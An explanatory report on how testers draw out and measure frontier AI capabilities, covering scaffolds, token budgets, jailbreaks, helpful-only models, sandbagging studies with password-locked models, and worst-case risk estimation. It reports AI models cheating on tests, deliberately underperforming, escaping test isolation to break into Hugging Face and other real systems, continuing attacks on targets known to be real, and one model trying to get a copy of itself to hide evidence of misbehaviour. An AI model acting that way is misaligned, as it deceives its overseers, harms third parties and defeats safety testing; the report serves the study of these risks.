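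In a larger comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) also found big differences between scaffolds. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and office tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent had three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, a 28-point difference that was the largest in the study. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds.

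The design has several defects, some of which Starace describes. The ReAct agent had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had web search and an editor, so the 28-point difference reflects a change of tools as well as scaffold. Opus 4.7 gained almost equally from the planner-actor-rater scaffold and the third scaffold, which plans first and then executes. Those two had the same tools, so the tools may account for much of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, however, scored 75% in one of them and 86% in the other, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

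Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, contrary to the plan he had registered in advance. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace that reasoning, and so may help less in normal use. A fault in Anthropic's service interrupted many of the Claude runs, mainly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point figure leaves out the interrupted runs, and it falls to 14 if they are counted as wrong answers. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. The answers to the questions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

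Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the models fairly stable. A stable order is enough for a leaderboard, but a developer that has to act when a model reaches 50% needs a reliable absolute score.

### Larger token budgets

Giving an agent more tokens is the simplest form of elicitation, since the tester changes only a limit. Until recently it rarely helped, because agents lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes hacking tests that AISI and the company Irregular ran with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed earlier work so that the agent could continue past its context window. The newest models made good use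 of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. If each doubling added 4 points, the increase would add about 17 points, and another 17 would require a billion tokens.

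AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the frontier time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. The frontier also seemed to advance about 60% faster at the higher budget. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. These are the tasks on which newer models differ most from older ones.

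The ratio between the two horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow hacking challenges takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The two-hour horizon is also doubtful, because AISI has reported elsewhere that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on its longest challenges, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

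AISI's results on a single large task do not depend on a fitted curve. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving as the budget reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by AISI researchers, then examined whether the pattern holds outside hacking. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, all in the same simple scaffold. They also used AISI's data from two sets of hacking tests. The budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on TerminalBench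 (tasks at a computer's command line), FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many subjects). The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scores levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the program it has written.

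McFadyen and colleagues also changed what a score measures. A benchmark normally grades one submission, but they allowed up to 999. In one version of the test, a program told the model after each submission whether it was right and ended the run when it succeeded, so the score recorded whether the model succeeded at any point within the budget. This is a fair measure for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. It is generous for exam questions, because someone who needs the answer has nobody to tell them whether it is right. The feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Whether the score is a fair measure for programming tasks probably depends on whether the attacker can test the code.

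AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation is expensive only because it needs many tasks and many repeats. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls at first as the token budget rises, because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail. Someone who wants value for money would sensibly stop where it is lowest, but a wealthy attacker with one valuable target may continue well past that point. A risk tester who stops there could therefore miss attacks that such an attacker can afford.

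### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. GPT-4 gained 25 points from OpenAI's tuning because the base model had received no such training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 29 points on SWE-bench Verified when the comparison started from a deliberately simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages. In METR's 2026 test, the starting scaffolds already allowed millions of tokens, and Triframe weighed several options before each action, so the commercial programs had little left to add. No single figure for the elicitation gap can therefore apply to every model, and a forecaster can do little with an estimate without knowing which scaffold it started from.

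The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the type of task. METR saw no benefit from quadrupling Claude Code's budget on its mainly software-related tasks, while AISI's agents solved additional hacking challenges between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Both results can be right, and AISI noted that METR's findings might mean that the gains do not continue at high budgets on all software tasks. A program that works well with a user present may also do worse when it runs unattended, so a good commercial product is not necessarily a good way to draw out a model's ability in a test.

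METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI's agents, built on models released two or three years later, were still improving at 100 times that budget. A token limit that was generous for an older model can therefore hide much of what a newer one can do.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on what the tester leaves unchanged. The part due to missing basic training has probably almost gone for released models, because developers now do that training themselves. METR has repeatedly compared commercial scaffolds with its own since April 2025 and found no major advantage for the commercial ones, which suggests that scaffolds account for a modest part of the gap on programming tasks. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds. The three Claude models matched this prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones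 the most capable, Opus 4.7, was the most sensitive to its scaffold. Because the experiment's design had defects, this is only weak evidence that the gap is growing, but it does not support the idea that the gap closes by itself as models improve.

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a tester who keeps a low limit underestimates them by a growing margin. The tester can close much of this gap by raising the limit. AISI now runs models at several budgets and looks for the point at which a larger one no longer lets them solve harder tasks.

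### The dispute over hidden ability

Some researchers believe that current models have considerable undiscovered ability, and that safety policies take too little account of it. People discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, by trying prompts, building scaffolds and studying the model's internals. Companies now move on to the next model before thoroughly exploring the current one. If that leaves abilities undiscovered, a model may reach a danger threshold before its developer notices. These researchers don't think they need to name a task that today's models could do with better elicitation, because three years ago nobody could have listed the techniques in use today.

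Sceptics reply that developers have already drawn out most of their models' ability. Companies now train models extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so the models have learned to use their abilities on tasks like those in many tests. Sceptics also point to METR's 2024 experiment, where a serious effort by outsiders added far less than OpenAI's own tuning had. They doubt that any amount of scaffolding would bring the best models of 18 months ago up to today's level. In their experience, most failures on difficult programming tasks come from poor understanding, and a prompt that fixes one often works because a person has put the hard part of the solution into it.

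The two sides disagree less about untidy tasks whose success is hard to check, such as running a small business. Sceptics accept that models may underperform on these. They suggest measuring how well a model does on the kinds of task it practised in training and assuming, to be safe, that better elicitation could make it do as well on untidy ones. Their opponents think this gives a useful estimate but not a guarantee, because it covers only gaps that somebody has thought of. The first reasoning models, which learned to work through problems at length before answering, are a difficult precedent for the sceptics because they showed that a new kind of training could draw much more out of models than people had expected.

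The sides also differ on whether gains from enormous amounts of computing should count. Sceptics tend to set these gains aside as too expensive to be practical. That argument fails at the budgets AISI tested, because a 50-million-token hacking attempt cost $10 on average, which almost any criminal could afford. The argument is stronger at larger budgets, because each further doubling adds only about the same number of points. Five more doublings would raise the average cost of an attempt from $10 to $320, and an attacker may need many attempts.

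The evidence therefore favours the sceptics on programming tasks of moderate length, where METR found plain scaffolds as good as commercial ones, and their opponents on long hacking tasks, at least in tests with the usual token limits. None of these experiments measured the gap for biological and chemical weapons, so they support neither side there. The sceptics' best argument, that companies have already drawn the ability out, is weakest for these weapons, because developers train models to refuse such work and have little commercial reason to train them to excel at it.

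## Refusal, deliberate underperformance and cheating in tests

Better tools and larger token budgets make no difference if a model refuses to start a dangerous task. A model that does start may underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, or it may cheat, which raises its score.

### Refusal and access

Testers usually deal with refusal by using a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained to follow even harmful instructions. Redwood Research points out that this is convenient because one such model works for many different tests. It is also realistic because attackers can get around refusals. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

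An outside tester who receives only the released model has to use jailbreaks to get past its refusals. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) notes that relying on jailbreaks makes it harder to bring out a model's abilities by prompting, and that the result is only a lower bound because people regularly discover new jailbreaks. If the tester scores only the tasks that the model attempts, the results will probably leave out the most dangerous tasks, since those are the ones the model is likely to refuse.

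Some outside testers now get better access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and access to the model's unedited reasoning. AISI also tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts.

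That result describes the model without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have. A developer needs to know both what the public version would let an ordinary user do and what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its guardrails. A tester without a helpful-only model can measure the first fairly well but has to guess at the second.

### The argument that a model is not holding back

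A helpful-only model might still deliberately underperform. In the Redwood Research post on elicitation, Josh Clymer sets out an argument a developer could use to show that prompting such a model brings out nearly everything it can do.

The developer begins by listing the ways in which the model might underperform when prompted. Clymer's list includes sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a tendency to imitate people. For example, a model asked to fool a program that monitors its internal signals might write what a person would write, without working out how to fool the monitor. This step is weak because the list can contain only what somebody has thought of. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, GPT-5 had a habit of ending a run by offering further help to a user who was not there, which few people would have listed.

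The developer then argues that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This is plausible for behaviours that appear during this training, where the developer can correct them. An aversion to harm, for instance, should appear as soon as the training includes a few dangerous tasks. But the training cannot correct a behaviour that appears only in the test, such as holding back on the few tasks that decide whether the model is released.

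That leaves highly targeted sandbagging, which the developer has to argue is unlikely. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend of earlier models, and it may do better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. He also says that a model that holds back on only a few tasks produces an odd pattern, while one that holds back on many is working against a large staff of engineers who are trying to improve its performance.

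All of this evidence has gaps. Trends are hard to predict for many abilities, and nobody knows how good a model should be at something like fooling a monitor, so a low score there would not be surprising. Clymer also relied on the fact that models could barely reason about deception when he wrote, and this part of the evidence has aged worst. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither is a case of sandbagging, but a developer can no longer argue that its models are too simple to attempt it.

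A developer that cannot rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, so that the model gets less reward when it holds back. This works only if the model also holds back during training. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training will not correct the sandbagging. Training also requires someone who can recognise or demonstrate good work, and people may be unable to do either for a task at which the model is better than they are.

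### Experiments with locked models

Natural sandbagging is hard to study because researchers would first have to find a model that does it. Instead, they have built models with hidden abilities that they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small language models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers could measure each model's real ability by using the password. They then tried to recover that performance without it on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code.

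Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, although multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered much less performance. The locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their true level. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of whether each answer is right, also recovered most of the performance on programming. It did badly in mathematics because the locked model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

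*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. *Exploration Hacking* also showed that researchers can train a model to resist attempts to recover its capabilities through reinforcement learning.

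In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which a real tester does not know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, one team prepared five models. Some underperformed on certain tests unless given a password, while the others were harmless but had odd habits intended to mislead. A second team had to identify the underperformers.

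With 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their outputs and examine their internal signals, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming. One harmless model was a small public model that the first team had padded to look larger, so the second team expected more of it and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the second team classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

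Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models, though they established this for one of them only after the contest, because the team had run out of time. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models by 10 points, so a gain did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training could also raise a score by more than the password did. One model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges after training, but only 13 with the password. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on the task itself to remove any possible sandbagging, rather than depend on detecting it.

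Two of the results bear directly on Clymer's argument. First, training the models not to refuse nearly eliminated refusals but recovered none of the hidden ability, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, possibly because their training data were closer to the tests. Second, training on one task restored performance on others only in the model that underperformed widely. The model that underperformed only on hacking did not improve at hacking when trained on other tasks. This matches Clymer's worry about targeted sandbagging, although the evidence comes from a single model.

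Researchers had trained all these models to underperform. A model that decided on its own to underperform might be easier to catch if it had to reason about its plan in writing, or harder to catch if it adapted to the tester's efforts. In Taylor and colleagues' main contest, both underperforming models came from the same base model, and only one team tried to find them. The study is good evidence that detection can fail, but it cannot show how often.

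### Cheating

Cheating raises a model's score, whereas refusal and deliberate underperformance lower it. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to do better without solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

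METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure. When METR left the runs out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours. The interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

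None of the three rules is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to days of programming. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It said this had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

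A faulty test can inflate a score even if the model breaks no rule. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders. These faults make it less certain that the result applies to real companies. However, AISI's fixed budget and simple scaffold probably caused the test to underestimate the models' abilities.

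### Tests that reached real systems

A tester who removes a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability depends on the test environment to contain it. In 2026, several environments failed to do so.

OpenAI's case began in July, when its models tried to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline got around those restrictions, shared discoveries on an unauthorised message board and searched outside systems for answers. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

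Ninety-three percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most of the agents already had the correct secret by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack added nothing to their scores.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

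Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

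In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, that the first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports similar trouble in government testing by AISI, during which Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations.

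"Safeguards off" meant different things at the two companies.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Anthropic's runs reported in July |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | reduced for hacking requests | still in place; these were not helpful-only models |
| Classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) | off | off |
| Monitoring | the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running | the usual misuse monitoring was off |
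| Isolation from the internet | in place, but the models got around it | missing by mistake |

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company disabled safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. That justifies weakening refusals and running without classifiers, because refusals and classifiers would have stopped the models from trying. It does not justify running without a monitor that alerts staff without interrupting the model. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods while investigating the incident.

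OpenAI also found afterwards that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. It did not report whether their scores also fell, which a tester would need to know before adopting the safer set-up. In Anthropic's runs, models that still had their refusal training attacked anyway, mostly believing that the targets were part of the exercise, so training to refuse is not enough by itself.

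### Which of these problems a benchmark shares

Refusals hardly affect benchmarks of everyday work such as SWE-bench, because a request to fix a bug gives a model no reason to refuse. They lower scores on hacking benchmarks, but a customer choosing a product would want the score to reflect them. Refusals are a source of error only when the test is meant to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them.

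Sandbagging matters much less on a leaderboard, where the developer wants a high score, than in a safety test, where a low score may spare it expensive safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a company hiding its models' abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions.

Cheating affects both kinds of test about equally. METR's time horizons come from ordinary software tasks, so the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol does not come from testing for catastrophic risk. The agents' escapes also began outside risk testing. By OpenAI's account, agents first used the message board on 12 May and first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, both during training and weeks before the ExploitGym runs that led to Hugging Face.

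## Three meanings of "worst case"

In the worked example, the tester had in mind a criminal gang with ordinary technical skills. A gang of expert hackers would be a worse case. Another is that a hospital's own AI assistant handles a million requests correctly and then, without any attack, deletes the patient records. A third is an attack that shuts every hospital in a country during an epidemic, which is very unlikely to succeed whoever attempts it.

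Researchers call all of these "worst cases", but each requires different work. To learn what expert hackers could do with a model, a tester has to draw out at least as much ability as they could. To find a fault that appears once in a million requests, the tester needs a huge number of samples or a way to extrapolate from fewer. Testing the model reveals little about the damage from a nationwide attack, which depends mostly on the hospitals.

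### The most capable plausible misuser

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and modify. It is concerned about the few highly motivated users, who could also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it had to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which describes only the released version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained gpt-oss as a malicious actor might. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect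 specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. This limits how capable a plausible attacker can be, because an organisation that could build such a model would have little need of gpt-oss.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA did not fall much. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another at hacking. The biology version trained with a web browser on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes. The hacking version trained on 264 command-line challenges.

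For comparison, the team used o3 and three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below "High", the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The version fine-tuned for hacking improved little. On the hacking tests, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which extra training on hacking did not fix.

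Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges at least once. A well-funded attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws might manage this. On a live system, that many attempts would probably get the attacker detected.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

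The design was demanding, but the conclusion depended on a close judgement. METR (2025) reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six urgent recommendations, but not with the response to its request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. This matters because o3 was already close to "High", having beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR also noted that the threat model left out the possibility that a biology company retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publishes the result for anyone to use.

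Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used limited training data and simple scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold can change a score a great deal. They fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, and tested the other open models as released, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That bias strengthens their finding that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. But their estimate of what attackers could achieve with the published files will become less reliable as methods improve.

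Other open-weight models have since raised the same problem. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes a study in which her team found that open-weight models were roughly as capable as the leading closed ones and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They judge that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so their judgement needs independent confirmation.

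Developers still rely largely on judgement to decide how capable a misuser to assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that current practice lacks a systematic, detailed way to describe potential attackers. Without one, two developers could both claim to have tested the worst case, even if one assumed a student with a laptop and the other a well-funded laboratory.

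### The rarest behaviour over many uses

A model can also do serious harm in the hands of somebody who wishes none. Suppose that it does something terrible once in every million uses, on average, and that each use is independent of the others. Its average score for good behaviour is 99.9999%, and a test of 1,000 uses has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. But the chance that it appears at least once in a million uses is

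1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The same formula applies to an attacker who tries many times, but here nobody needs to be trying to cause the behaviour. A widely used model may receive a billion requests a day, so if the behaviour occurs once in a million requests, it would occur about 1,000 times daily. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests without an incident.

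The break-ins Anthropic found when it reviewed its hacking tests are a real example, since they occurred in only about one run in 23,500. If every run had been equally likely to include a break-in, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer once in a million requests. The first has the same chance of giving it on every request. The second is safe on almost all requests, but one request in 10,000 has a wording that produces the dangerous answer 1% of the time. The two models are equally risky in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that wording has a 63% chance of getting the dangerous answer from the second model within 100 attempts, and almost no chance of getting it from the first.

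Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. For each request *i*, they measure an elicitation probability p_i, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers each of *n* requests once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

A tester who records only whether each answer was good or bad learns almost nothing when every answer is good. The probability of a bad answer is more informative, since a one-in-1,000 chance is much more worrying than a one-in-a-billion chance. The researchers could usually calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, without generating thousands of answers, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word.

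They then forecast how the highest probability would grow with the number of requests. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggested a pattern that their data mostly fitted. If Q is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −ln Q shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer tests 1,000 requests. The tenth-worst request has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.18 and then 3.89. The developer would expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, even though sampling one answer to each of the original 1,000 requests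 would very probably have produced no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate.

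A tenfold error is tolerable when a developer wants to know whether a risk is negligible or serious, but it is too large for setting a precise safety limit. The largest test covered 500,000 requests, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day. Each forecast also depends on only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so an unusual sample can distort it. Most seriously, the method assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Attackers adapt their requests to the model, and a new product may attract unexpected users. The method is therefore better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to determined misuse, which still has to be tested with a simulated attacker.

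### The most severe outcome, however unlikely

The expected toll combines likelihood and severity by multiplying an event's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. An accident with a 10% chance of killing 100 people has an expected toll of 10. An attack with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing ten million has an expected toll of 100, so by this measure it deserves ten times as much attention, even though it almost certainly won't happen.

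Testers can count how many challenges a model solves, but nobody can measure a one-in-100,000 chance of an unprecedented attack. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of harmful outcomes, leave a margin for uncertainty, and err on the side of safety where data are scarce. They acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range. If the probability in the example could plausibly be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, the expected toll would range from 10 to 10,000.

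They also object to considering only spectacular attacks. In their view, widespread discrimination or job losses may build up through the ordinary use of many systems until they become intolerable too. A test built around a single imagined catastrophe would miss such gradual harm.

Testing can still narrow the part of the estimate that covers how much a model increases an attacker's chance of success. The rest depends on factors such as the attacker's motives, access to materials and the strength of society's defences. A developer's claim to have tested for a catastrophe therefore combines a measurement of the model with many assumptions about the world.

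### Which mistake costs more

Any test can mislead a developer in two ways. The developer may release a dangerous model without a safeguard, or put a needless safeguard on a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of a missed danger and N the cost of a needless safeguard, each compared with the cost of making the right decision. Without the safeguard, the expected cost of error is p × M, and with it the expected cost is (1 − p) × N. The safeguard is therefore worth adding when

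p × M > (1 − p) × N, which is the same as p > N / (M + N)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, N / (M + N) is 1/100, and the safeguard is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should add it only when danger is more likely than not. If the safeguard would prevent only half of the harm, leaving it out is about half as bad, and the 1% threshold rises to about 2%.

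The same reasoning shows how good a test has to be. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that its test detects 80% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%. That is still above 1%, so the developer should add the safeguard. The developer could justify leaving it out only if the test detected at least about 91% of dangerous models. A test done with little elicitation effort is unlikely to detect that many.

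A company usually bears most of the cost of a safeguard but not the full cost of a catastrophe its model helps cause. If it would suffer only a tenth of the harm, the ratio of costs to the company is 9.9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and acting in its own interest it would add the safeguard only above a probability of about 9%. This gives outsiders a reason to care where a company sets its thresholds and who checks its tests.

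Some companies act on warning signs even when a model is below their own thresholds. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an independent study with nearly 800 participants that concluded the model was below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participants with the model produced better technical plans for radiological attacks, so Amazon added filters and monitoring for that subject.

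For a benchmark author, overstating a model's ability is usually a worse error than understating it. If the model had memorised the answers, or a researcher had tuned the prompt on the test questions, the published score is too high and other researchers may build on the error. Excluding doubtful successes is therefore good practice for a benchmark, but a risk tester who excludes them may call a dangerous model safe. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times as long when it counted runs with cheating as successes rather than failures. The lower figure is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a risk tester has to consider how much of the difference might be real ability.

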